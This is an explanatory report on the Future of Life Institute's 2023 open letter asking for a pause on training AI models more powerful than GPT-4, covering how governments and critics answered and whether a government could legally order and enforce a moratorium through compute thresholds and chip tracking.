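# The 2023 pause letter's call for a government moratorium on training giant AI models

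## What the letter asked governments to do

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from new technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. The letter's one sentence about governments said that if the laboratories could not enact such a pause "quickly", "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". No government has done so.

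A pause, in this sense, is a halt that the laboratories agree to among themselves, while a moratorium is a temporary halt that a government orders and enforces. The difference matters because a company can drop a pause whenever it likes. Press coverage often did not distinguish between them. For example, Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, called the whole proposal a moratorium.

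The Future of Life Institute's short letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI announced GPT-4, then its newest language model (Willison 2023). Most readers first saw the letter on 29 March, when Kahn's report appeared. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer* gives the same date for Bengio's signature. Bengio founded Mila, a Quebec research institute, and holds the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

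Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the letter. They consulted Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations, according to FLI's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023). Everyone else first saw the letter when FLI asked them to sign it. The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the heads of the smaller AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture, and a few research scientists at Google's DeepMind. FLI's list of prominent signatories includes no chief executive from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, the companies closest to training a model more powerful than GPT-4.

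Sources differ on how many people signed the letter. Kahn counted over 1,100 signatures on the first day, and two days later Akhil (2023) reported more than 30,000 in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, but a PDF that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) made on 5 May 2023 gives 27,565. A February 2026 copy of the letter's web page, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, gives 33,705, while FLI's own site has also shown 31,810. False names may account for some of the variation. The embargoed text leaked on social media before FLI was ready, pranksters added the names of people who had never signed, and FLI then tightened its checks.

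The moratorium would have applied to training, which is a less familiar target of regulation than a product. A training run is the long computation that uses data to set a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. It happens before release, usually out of public sight. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It equals the number of chips, times the operations each chip performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds. Training GPT-4 and its nearest rivals took thousands of specialised chips working for months.

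### The terms of the request

In the letter's third paragraph, FLI called on "all AI labs" to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". In the next sentence it narrowed this to a pause that would "include all key actors", and its FAQ referred to a "very small pool" of organisations able to train at that scale. Other research could continue, as could the sale and use of models already on the market, and FLI wanted more work on making existing systems accurate, interpretable and safe.

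The halt would last at least six months, with no maximum. It also had to be "public and verifiable", meaning that outsiders could check whether the laboratories were complying. As Kahn noticed on the first day, the letter contains no method for checking and no definition of a model's power.

The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories failed to agree to a pause. This trigger is unusual because it requires neither an accident nor a regulator's finding that a model is dangerous.

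The government clause gives no further detail. It sets no date for "quickly", so nobody could say when the laboratories' time had run out. "Governments" might mean the United States alone or every country with a large data centre, and the clause names no agency to act for any of them. It also specifies no legal instrument, such as a statute or an emergency order, and no penalty for a company that trained anyway. The natural reading is that a moratorium would keep the terms of the failed pause, applying to systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but this is an inference.

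The most awkward gap in the proposal is how a moratorium would end. The letter asks for a pause of at least six months, during which the laboratories would write shared safety protocols to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Three weeks later, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) described the request as a pause "until they have protocols in place" that meet this standard. The first version could end after six months, but the second could last for years, since nobody in 2023 knew how to show that a large language model was safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Neither document names a person or body to decide whether the laboratories had met the standard.

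Some of this vagueness comes with the form, since a one-page open letter meant for thousands of signatures cannot carry definitions and schedules. The letter also gave policymakers a longer list of things to build in the meantime, including new regulatory authorities, tracking of "large pools of computational capability", liability for harm and public money for safety research. These were meant for the long run, but the moratorium clause asked for something governments could do at once. In the next three weeks, FLI published two more documents that might have supplied the missing details.

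### What FLI added

The FAQ of 31 March partly supplies a measure. FLI wrote that most researchers regard the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for how powerful the resulting model is, so a pause "could, for example, apply to training runs exceeding some threshold". This is an improvement on "more powerful than GPT-4" because a company can estimate the size of a run before starting it, but cannot test the power of a model that does not yet exist.

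FLI did not give the threshold a number. Setting one would have been difficult because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, so a government that wanted to forbid anything larger would first have had to find out how much GPT-4 took. FLI's *Policymaking in the Pause* relied on an outside estimate by Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch, according to which GPT-4 took about eight times as much compute as the next largest model, Minerva, and about seventy times as much as GPT-3.

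FLI also wrote in the FAQ that it believed the companies "themselves would like a pause" but kept training because they feared that their rivals would not stop. A public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. If FLI was right, this is also the best argument for the government clause, because a voluntary pause depends on competitors trusting one another, while an order that binds everyone does not. FLI did not make this argument in the FAQ or explain how a state would order a halt if the companies never made such a commitment.

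It is unclear whether the AI companies wanted to stop. FLI cited the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, who had acknowledged serious risks and called for regulation, but this does not show that they wanted a halt. People who signed the letter disagreed about the companies' motives. For *Why They're Worried*, a student project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told them that the companies did not trust one another enough to stop. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that they wanted to. He thought that anyone with a chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence would not let a group of researchers or ethicists get in the way. Companies might welcome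 an enforced halt if Kuipers is right, but they would fight it if Perilli is.

The FAQ's historical precedent does not clarify the government's role much either. FLI cited the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. Before the conference, biologists had voluntarily halted certain experiments while they worked out safety rules, which makes the halt a model for the pause rather than for a government moratorium. A footnote to the letter lists other technologies that society had stopped or slowed, including human cloning and gain-of-function research (experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous), but it does not specify who stopped them or by what legal means.

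*Policymaking in the Pause*, which FLI published on 12 April and revised a week later, has a title that might lead readers to expect a moratorium. The table lists its seven recommendations and how each would have affected a laboratory about to start a training run larger than GPT-4's.

| Recommendation | Effect on a new training run |
|---|---|
| Mandatory third-party auditing and certification | None directly; the certificate is a condition of deployment, after training |
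| Regulated access to large amounts of compute | Delay until the laboratory completes a risk assessment |
| National AI agencies | Depends on the powers each agency receives |
| Liability for harm caused by AI | None directly; a higher expected cost if the model later does damage |
| Measures against leaks of models, including watermarks | None |
| More public funding for technical safety research | None |
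| Standards for identifying and managing AI-generated content | None |

Only the second recommendation would restrict companies' access to chips. FLI wanted governments to require a comprehensive risk assessment, and a plan for reducing the risks, before granting access to large amounts of specialised computing power. To enforce this, governments would monitor the use of compute in data centres, suppliers of chips and cloud services would have to know who their customers were, and firmware on the chips would alert regulators to large unauthorised runs. These measures would provide much, if not all, of what a moratorium would need.

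FLI's proposal is still a permit system. A moratorium stops every training run above a set threshold for a period, however careful the company is. Under this one, a company could start training the day after it finished the required assessment. FLI asked only for the "completion" of an assessment and did not say that a regulator could refuse permission after reading it. The third recommendation might have supplied that power. It follows a blueprint by the economist Anton Korinek for an agency that would set a threshold for oversight, require impact assessments and have "enforcement authority to act upon risks" that the assessments identified. Such an agency could perhaps order a company to stop, but FLI did not list that among its powers, and the agency did not exist.

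None of the brief's seven recommendations would have imposed the moratorium the letter asked governments to institute. FLI offered them "regardless of whether the labs will heed our call" and conceded that governments might not manage all of them in six months. A pause, it said, would "hold the moving target still" while they tried. The brief treats a pause as helpful to regulation but does not specify what measure a government could adopt to impose one.

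### Whether the laboratories paused

The clause called for government action only if the laboratories failed to agree to a pause, and for a few weeks it was arguable whether they had failed. On 13 April 2023, answering a question about the letter by video link at an MIT event, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that an earlier version had claimed OpenAI was already training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time," he said (SiliconANGLE, 2023). In May he told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had no plans to begin within the next six months.

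Taken at face value, this meant that the leading laboratory would stay below the letter's threshold for about as long as FLI had asked. But it was not the pause the letter called for, because Altman was describing OpenAI's own schedule, which the company could change, and he gave outsiders no way to check it. He also thought the letter focused on the wrong thing. In remarks reported in The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*, he said OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4 that had safety issues the letter "totally left out". A halt limited to larger training runs would not have covered that work. His proposal at the U.S. Senate hearing, recorded in *Senate Hearing 118-037*, was closer to a legal instrument than anything in the letter's government clause. He proposed an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and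 could revoke the licence.

A pause by "all key actors" had to include Google, which announced in May 2023 that its next-generation model, Gemini, was "still in training" and already showed abilities that earlier models lacked (Google, 2023). The announcement has no figure for training compute, so Gemini might have fallen short of GPT-4. But a verifiable pause would have obliged Google either to stop training or to show that Gemini was below the GPT-4 threshold, and nothing in the announcement suggests that Google was considering either. No group of laboratories announced a joint halt that spring or in the six months that followed. The condition for a moratorium was therefore met by late September 2023, even on a generous reading of "quickly".

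Almost none of the signatories who answered Struckman and Kupiec had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several had regulators in mind from the start. "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will," said Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol. The sample is small and self-selected, but the interviews date from the spring of 2023, too early for hindsight to have shaped the answers. That September, Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who is FLI's president, said in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) that he was "never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause" and had mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing whether to slow down. If so, the organisers expected the laboratories to carry on, and the "if" in the government clause was close to a formality. That makes it stranger that they had so little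 to tell governments about what to do next.

When the six months ran out, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) came close to admitting that governments had lacked the means to impose the moratorium its letter had asked for. In FLI's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023), its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said that "the steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now" and that leaders needed the technical and legal capability to halt development when it became dangerous.

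A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the AI companies "have not paused" and that "if anything they have sped up", with vast investments in the infrastructure for still larger training runs. He concluded that safety would "have to be imposed from the outside" and that lawmakers must find the courage to impose it. The measures he listed were audited safety protocols, stronger regulators, liability, research funding and better cybersecurity, but he did not repeat the request for a moratorium.

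## How governments and critics answered in 2023

The letter's call for a government moratorium named no country, so no particular president or minister had to answer it. Officials replied when reporters or legislators pressed them, usually by addressing the easier question of whether AI needed rules at all.

### The United States

On Wednesday 29 March, Fox News asked the White House for its reaction to the letter. The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, referred the question to the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security and foreign policy. The council signalled that it would respond quickly, but more than 24 hours later it had sent no comment.

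A reporter tried again at the next day's briefing, asking whether the administration would regulate AI as the signatories wanted. According to the White House transcript, Jean-Pierre replied that the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights already dealt with many of the letter's concerns and that a "comprehensive process" was under way, but she had nothing to announce. The Blueprint, which the White House published in October 2022, sets out five principles for automated systems, covering safety, discrimination, privacy, explanation and access to a human alternative. It is not legally binding and contains no procedure for halting a training run.

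President Biden met his science advisers on 4 April to discuss AI. VentureBeat noted that he did not mention the letter. In his remarks (Biden 2023, *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers*), he again cited the Blueprint and told technology companies to make sure their products were safe "before making them public", a duty that would begin only at release. Asked whether AI was dangerous, he answered, "It remains to be seen. It could be."

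None of the five members of Congress whom Fox News quoted that week endorsed the moratorium. Senator Michael Bennet, a Democrat, could imagine a new agency in the long run but wanted the industry to police itself for now. JD Vance, then a Republican senator, thought it was too early for Congress to commit to any strategy.

The Senate came closest to debating the idea on 16 May, at the end of the hearing where Altman proposed a licensing agency. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked each of the three witnesses about a six-month moratorium, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the letter, said that he took it "spiritually, not literally". He preferred a moratorium on deployment, so that no company could release a system to 100 million people without outside review. Altman objected to a "calendar-clock pause"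 because he did not know what the companies would do after the six months. Christina Montgomery of IBM doubted that a pause was practical. Hawley asked her whether a pause wouldn't help companies write safety protocols, as FLI had argued, but he soon moved on to a different remedy, a federal right for injured people to sue AI companies.

Two Democrats then dismissed the request. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said "the world won't wait" and added that the country's adversaries were moving ahead. Cory Booker pointed out that no body existed to enforce a pause and concluded that "nobody's pausing". Marcus, the only witness who had signed the letter, agreed with Booker rather than defending the pause, and explained that he had signed to draw attention to the problem.

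The administration took steps short of a moratorium later in the year. In July it obtained voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including testing before release. On 30 October Biden signed an executive order that required developers to notify the government about training runs above 10^26 operations, several times the outside estimates for GPT-4, and to share the results of their safety tests, but allowed them to continue the runs they reported.

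### The European Union

The most considered official reply came from twelve members of the European Parliament (2023) who were working on the AI Act, the EU's draft law on AI. They belonged to five political groups, from the Greens to the conservatives. In an open letter in April, they wrote that they shared some of FLI's concerns but disagreed with its "more alarmist statements". Fox News reported that one signatory, Dragoş Tudorache, called the request for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist" but also a signal that the subject needed serious political attention.

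The twelve neither backed nor expressly refused a moratorium. They admitted that the AI Act had been designed around specific high-risk uses and needed additional rules for general-purpose systems. They promised to write such rules for foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. They also asked Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to convene a world summit on principles for developing, controlling and deploying very powerful AI. They came near FLI's request only when they invited other countries, "including non-democratic ones", to exercise restraint.

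The European Parliament added duties for foundation models to its draft of the EU AI Act in June 2023, and the political agreement reached that December included a version of them. Under the Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to carry systemic risk. Its developer has to evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but does not have to stop training.

### The United Kingdom and the Bletchley summit

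On 30 March, a member of Britain's House of Commons asked the technology department to respond to the letter, and a member of the House of Lords asked what plans the government had to seek a six-month pause through the UN Security Council. Ministers answered both questions on 17 April.

Paul Scully, a junior minister, answered the first question. In his reply, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he cast doubt on some of the signatures, said that researchers cited by FLI were unhappy, and noted that the letter was "not expressly targeted towards the UK or any other government". The Foreign Office used the same phrase in its reply to the Lords question and mentioned neither the Security Council nor a pause. The phrase is accurate but evasive, since FLI had asked governments in general to step in.

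Scully then said that British policy was "aligned with the calls to action in FLI's letter". He cited a new central function for monitoring risks, a taskforce on foundation models and a white paper on AI regulation published on the day the letter became news. This fairly described FLI's longer list of policy requests but left out the moratorium.

The British government's tone changed within weeks. In May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and his government acknowledged that AI might pose an existential risk. In June he announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety, a meeting that European legislators had requested with a different host. When a peer asked on 26 June about progress towards a global agreement on advanced AI, the minister Viscount Camrose pointed to the autumn summit (Parallel Parliament, 2023). Matt Clifford,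 who helped to organise the summit, later told a UK parliamentary committee that its timing and focus on safety reflected an "inflection point" in the technology. The letter may have helped to create the mood for a summit, but it is hard to show that it caused one.

There was little public pressure for stronger measures. The UK Parliament petition *Seek a global moratorium on development of AI technology* welcomed Sunak's recognition of existential risk and asked him to pursue a worldwide halt until safety research caught up. It collected 145 signatures in six months, far short of the 10,000 needed for a government response.

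The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". A smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that public bodies would help test new models before release. A week later, the British government presented the testing agreement and the companies' publication of their safety policies to the House of Commons as the main achievements (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023).

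The statement also promoted "responsible capability scaling", which it compared to a smoke alarm. Under such a policy, a developer decides in advance which dangerous capabilities would require stronger safeguards, and holds back if those safeguards are not ready. In 2023, this was the closest official policy came to supporting a halt. However, the developer would set the conditions and decide whether they had been met, so this report classes it as a conditional pause.

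No British law followed. Camrose told the Lords on 14 November that ministers were "by no means anti legislation" but did not want to legislate too early, according to Parallel Parliament. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told a committee not to expect an AI bill in that session of Parliament.

### China and the United Nations

No Chinese ministry appears to have responded to the letter itself. The most supportive statement came from an unsigned opinion column in China Daily, a state newspaper. *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023) said on 3 April that it was time to press "a suspension button" for giant AI systems. The column's photo caption reported that leading Chinese technology companies did not want a pause. A newspaper column, even in state media, is weak evidence of a government's intentions.

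For *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), the Beijing research centres CLAI and CAIEG surveyed 566 people in China in the week after the letter appeared. About 27 per cent supported FLI's pause, and another 6 per cent wanted a wider one covering all large models. About 31 per cent were opposed, and 30 per cent thought that a pause would not work. Regulation had much broader support. A mandatory ethics and safety framework for every large model used in public-facing services was favoured by 91 per cent of respondents, and by 83 per cent of those who opposed the pause. The respondents were anonymous volunteers, many of them in technical fields, so the percentages do not measure Chinese public opinion, but they suggest that Chinese specialists were about as divided as Western ones.

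China meanwhile regulated the release of AI services. Draft rules published on 11 April required companies to submit generative AI for a security assessment before offering it to the public. Fortune (2023) cited the rules to counter warnings from Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and others that a Western pause would only benefit China. The rules partly support that rebuttal, but they governed what chatbots could tell the public and did not limit the size of the models companies could train. In October, Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs presented later that day as the country's contribution to managing AI's risks.

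UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, responded on 30 March by urging countries to implement its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* immediately, Fox News reported. It said the text, which its member states had endorsed in November 2021, contained all the necessary safeguards. The Recommendation is not binding. The UN Security Council discussed AI on 18 July under a British presidency, three months after the Foreign Office had avoided the question about a pause there, but did not order a halt. According to the UN summary of the meeting, China's representative called AI a "double-edged sword" and the British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, warned that it could disrupt strategic stability.

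### Two actions that looked like a moratorium

On 30 March, days after the letter, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. News outlets reported this as a ban on ChatGPT. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models, that ChatGPT gave false information about people, and that nothing kept children from using it. It was also concerned about a data leak on 20 March. OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users.

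The order was not based on how powerful a model was, and OpenAI could keep training GPT-4's successors elsewhere. It also ended quickly. The Garante set out conditions in April, and OpenAI restored the service on the 28th after expanding its privacy notices, adding an age check and giving people a way to object to the use of their data. The investigation continued, and in December 2024 the authority announced a €15 million fine, which OpenAI said it would appeal.

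The other action began in Washington, also on 30 March. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit research group, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, to investigate OpenAI and block further commercial releases of GPT models until they met the agency's standards. It alleged that GPT-4 was biased, deceptive and a risk to privacy and public safety. The complaint relied on consumer law and targeted one company's sales, so it was not an attempt to carry out the pause letter's call for a government moratorium, though it was easy to mistake for one because the group's founder, Marc Rotenberg, had signed the letter. An FTC order on those lines would have stopped OpenAI from selling a new model but not from training one, and would not have applied to Google.

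An FTC investigation of OpenAI became public in July 2023. The agency asked about data security and false statements about real people. It did not order OpenAI to stop new releases, and the company launched GPT-4 Turbo that November.

### Whether the state should step in

Meyer (2023) noted in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* that much of the early commentary was hostile. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google said little. Some critics thought FLI wanted far too much from governments, and at least one thought it wanted far too little.

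Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's deep-learning research team, attacked the letter's call for a government moratorium. He wrote on Twitter that only governments could stop every team from training larger models, and that having them halt technologies they did not understand would be anti-competitive and "awful innovation policy". He also thought a pause would do great harm, because better models would help people in education and health care. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, joined him on 7 April for an online discussion, *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea*. LeCun accepted government regulation of products that reach the public but opposed regulating research and development, because he thought slowing it would hold back the knowledge that makes AI safer.

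LeCun rejected the letter but agreed with some signatories, including Marcus, that the state should intervene when developers release a model. Intervening then is enough if a model can do little harm while it stays in the laboratory. FLI was less confident of this, because developers discover many of a large model's abilities only after training it.

Policy analysts in Washington had a more practical complaint. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, said in TechTarget's *Effort to pause AI development lands with thud in Washington* that FLI's scenarios were remote from what language models could do. She feared that the letter would shift the debate from how to make AI systems safe to "simply how to make them stop". Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution was more sympathetic to the letter as a warning, but he denied that AI needed a fundamentally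 new system of governance. He wanted governments to "upgrade the legislative and regulatory efforts already underway", citing the AI Act and the Blueprint as examples. Neither was a strong example in March 2023, because the Blueprint was voluntary and the legislators in charge of the AI Act conceded a few weeks later that it did not adequately cover models like GPT-4.

FLI's letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, in support of its case. All four disagreed with the letter, and on 31 March they published a response through Gebru's DAIR Institute. In its newsletter, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, presented the two texts as framing the debate. The four wanted the state to act soon, but against harms that companies were already causing, such as the exploitation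 of workers and the spread of synthetic media. They called for laws that would make companies disclose their training data, label machine-generated content and answer for what their systems do. In their view, talk of powerful digital minds drew attention away from the people who build and profit from these systems.

FLI replied to this kind of criticism the same day in its FAQ, denying that it was unconcerned about present harms. It listed discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers among the problems that AI systems of any capability already cause. Tegmark told Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. These replies answered the charge of indifference, but FLI and its critics still disagreed about remedies, since the proposed halt would not have affected existing systems. FLI's later policy brief, which recommended audits, liability and labelling,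 was much closer to what the four authors wanted than the letter's call for a government moratorium had been.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, declined to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger. In an essay for *Time* on 29 March, he argued that building a superhumanly intelligent AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He thought a six-month pause would therefore achieve very little, and called for a moratorium that was "indefinite and worldwide". When a reporter read his prediction aloud at the White House briefing the next day, people in the room laughed, according to the transcript and Fox News. Jean-Pierre responded by again citing the administration's comprehensive process.

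Yudkowsky was much more specific than FLI about what governments would have to do. He wanted them to shut down the large computing clusters used for training, cap the computing power anyone could use for a training run, and lower the cap as algorithms improved. They would also track every specialised chip sold and make no exception for their own militaries. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster, he thought the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike. No government proposed anything of the kind in 2023, but in his essay Yudkowsky had offered an answer to the objection Booker raised seven weeks later, that nobody existed to enforce a halt.

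## Whether a government could have ordered and enforced a moratorium

Even a six-month pause at a few companies would have faced legal and practical obstacles. John Villasenor, who teaches engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, described them in *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, which Brookings published in the spring of 2023. He argued that no American authority clearly had the power to order a moratorium, that nobody could define precisely what it would forbid or catch a company that broke it, and that nobody would agree on when to lift it. He was writing about the United States, where OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have their headquarters.

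### Legal power

Villasenor found no federal or state body with "clear legal authority" to halt the training of large models. The FTC, for example, is partly responsible for protecting competition, and he pointed out that an FTC moratorium would make rival companies stop and restart at the same time. Congress has broad power to regulate commerce, but he expected a court challenge to any moratorium.

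Lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, examined a similar claim in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. They went through existing federal powers one by one and concluded that the executive could not license the creation of advanced models without a new law, although some powers came closer to allowing it than Villasenor's essay suggests.

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. A president could in theory reserve scarce chips for companies that met safety conditions, or order other companies to put different work first. LawAI considers this unlikely. No president has used the power to allocate materials since the end of the Cold War, and during the Covid-19 pandemic the government used its power over contracts to get more masks and ventilators made. The Act also shields companies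 from antitrust suits when they carry out voluntary agreements that the president has approved, and LawAI's examples include an agreement to pause the growth of training runs. The government was therefore better equipped to help the laboratories agree on a pause than to impose a moratorium.

Emergency powers offer no better legal basis for a moratorium. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers transactions with a foreign element and threats that come largely from abroad, so it could hardly stop OpenAI from training a model in Iowa. Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 looks more promising. In a national emergency, it lets the president close or seize certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation, which on a generous reading include most of the computers in a data centre. But the text refers to devices "suitable for use as a navigational aid", and no president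 has used the power on computers. A Lawfare analysis of a later plan for government review of AI models dismissed both statutes on the ground that courts would probably reject such stretched readings.

Export controls work faster, because the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement by letter with immediate effect, as it did on some of Nvidia's chip sales in August 2022. Showing controlled software to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, so the controls can restrict much of the work in a laboratory with foreign staff. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how the government used an export-control directive against two Anthropic models in June 2026. However, a company that trains a model in the United States with American staff is not exporting anything.

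Villasenor was right, then, that a moratorium needed an act of Congress. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reach the same conclusion from the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise policies of great economic or political importance. They think courts would probably uphold a law that made companies get approval before training or releasing a model. They also warn that agencies may write rules too slowly to keep up with AI, which is a problem for the letter's call for governments to act at once.

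The constitutional objection concerns free speech. The First Amendment protects the right to receive information, and Villasenor saw a "good (though untested) argument" that this gives a company with a lawfully built dataset the right to train a large model on it. Mark and Scher ask whether the software itself is speech. They think the Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write them and read one another's, but probably not a model's weights, because these direct a machine and are meaningless to a human reader. They draw on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case about an encryption program, which is not binding on any court today.

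This does not fully answer Villasenor's argument, which is about the data that goes into a model. A cap on training compute would be easier to defend than a rule about data or algorithms, because it limits the amount of computation regardless of subject matter, and companies could still publish research and train smaller models. But Mark and Scher expect approval rules to survive legal challenges partly because applicants get a procedure and a decision, which a flat six-month ban would not provide. A judge could also have suspended the ban during the case, possibly for all six months, since constitutional cases can take longer than that.

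The US government has halted research without a new statute when it was funding that research. In October 2014 the White House announced that federal agencies would stop funding new gain-of-function experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) exempted some projects and lifted the pause in December 2017, once the health department had a framework for reviewing such proposals. FLI had cited gain-of-function research as a precedent, but the government's power to halt that research came from its grants. It could only ask privately funded scientists to stop, and the leading AI laboratories were privately funded.

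Federal contracts might have given the government some of the same power over AI companies. LawAI suggests that the government could attach safety conditions to its contracts and forbid contractors from dealing with companies that broke those conditions. LawAI calls this approach novel and aggressive but thinks it would probably hold up in court. The conditions would have put pressure on Google and on Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, because both sell a lot to the government, though a company willing to give up that business could have kept training.

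### Where to draw the line

A law passed by Congress would have needed to define the forbidden training runs. Villasenor asked what size limit it would set, in what units, and who would do the measuring. FLI's FAQ had proposed training compute as the unit but gave no number. A figure for GPT-4 can be calculated from public estimates.

Besides the number of chips, their top speed and the length of the run, the calculation needs the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice (their utilisation). Unofficial accounts of GPT-4's training, which OpenAI has not confirmed, describe about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for about 95 days at roughly 35 per cent utilisation. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations a second for the kind of arithmetic that training uses. Ninety-five days is about 8.2 million seconds, so:

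25,000 × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.35 × (8.2 × 10^6) ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

OpenAI reported that GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and an outside estimate in FLI's policy brief put GPT-4 at about seventy times as much, which also comes to roughly 2.2 × 10^25. The two estimates may share some assumptions, so their agreement is only mildly reassuring. Still, a legislator could have written "2 × 10^25 FLOP" into a bill and been roughly right.

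Newer chips shorten training runs. Nvidia's H100, the A100's successor, performs about 990 trillion operations a second in the same arithmetic. The table gives the time each of three clusters would need to reach GPT-4's estimated compute and the two thresholds that governments later adopted, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The utilisation figures are assumptions.

| Cluster | 10^25 FLOP | GPT-4 (about 2.2 × 10^25) | 10^26 FLOP |
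|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 A100s at 35% utilisation | 42 days | 95 days | 424 days |
| 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation | 29 days | 66 days | 293 days |
| 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation | 3 days | 6 to 7 days | 29 days |

By 2024, companies were building clusters of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A training run the size of GPT-4's, which took three months on the original hardware, would have taken less than a week on one of these clusters, leaving inspectors much less time to find a forbidden run while it was under way.

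Better algorithms would weaken a fixed compute cap over time, because they let a company build an equally capable model with less compute. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that in computer vision the compute needed for a given performance halved about every nine months, with wide uncertainty. If language models improved at the same rate, a training run capped at GPT-4's compute would be equivalent to a 2023 run with about 1.6 times that compute after six months, and sixteen times after three years. So a fixed cap would have worked fairly well for the six-month pause FLI asked for, but badly for an open-ended one.

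*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) accepts that any fixed compute cap goes out of date, and proposes that an expert panel revise it regularly, lowering it whenever a new model matches the best existing performance with less compute. Villasenor's worry about loopholes is harder to address, because companies can also improve a finished model by training it further or letting it compute for longer before it answers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) questions whether large training runs are still the main chokepoint. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), a halt may have to cover further training, running models and even research on algorithms. Each addition would make the law more intrusive, and limits on research would revive the free-speech objection in its strongest form.

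### Catching violations

Villasenor thought violations would be "nearly impossible to detect" unless an employee talked. He compared AI with nuclear weapons, where inspectors can look for uranium and centrifuges, which are hard to obtain and have few other uses. AI needs data and computing power, which are easy to get and have endless legitimate uses. He expected the government to resort to asking companies and universities to certify that they were obeying, though it would have no reliable list of whom to ask.

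This is true of computing in general but much less so of training runs on GPT-4's scale. In 2023 only a handful of companies could attempt one, all well known in the industry. Such a run also needs chips that very few firms can make. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone builds the most advanced lithography machines. They conclude that governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to the data centre, or stop production altogether. On supply, the nuclear comparison is therefore evidence against Villasenor's argument.

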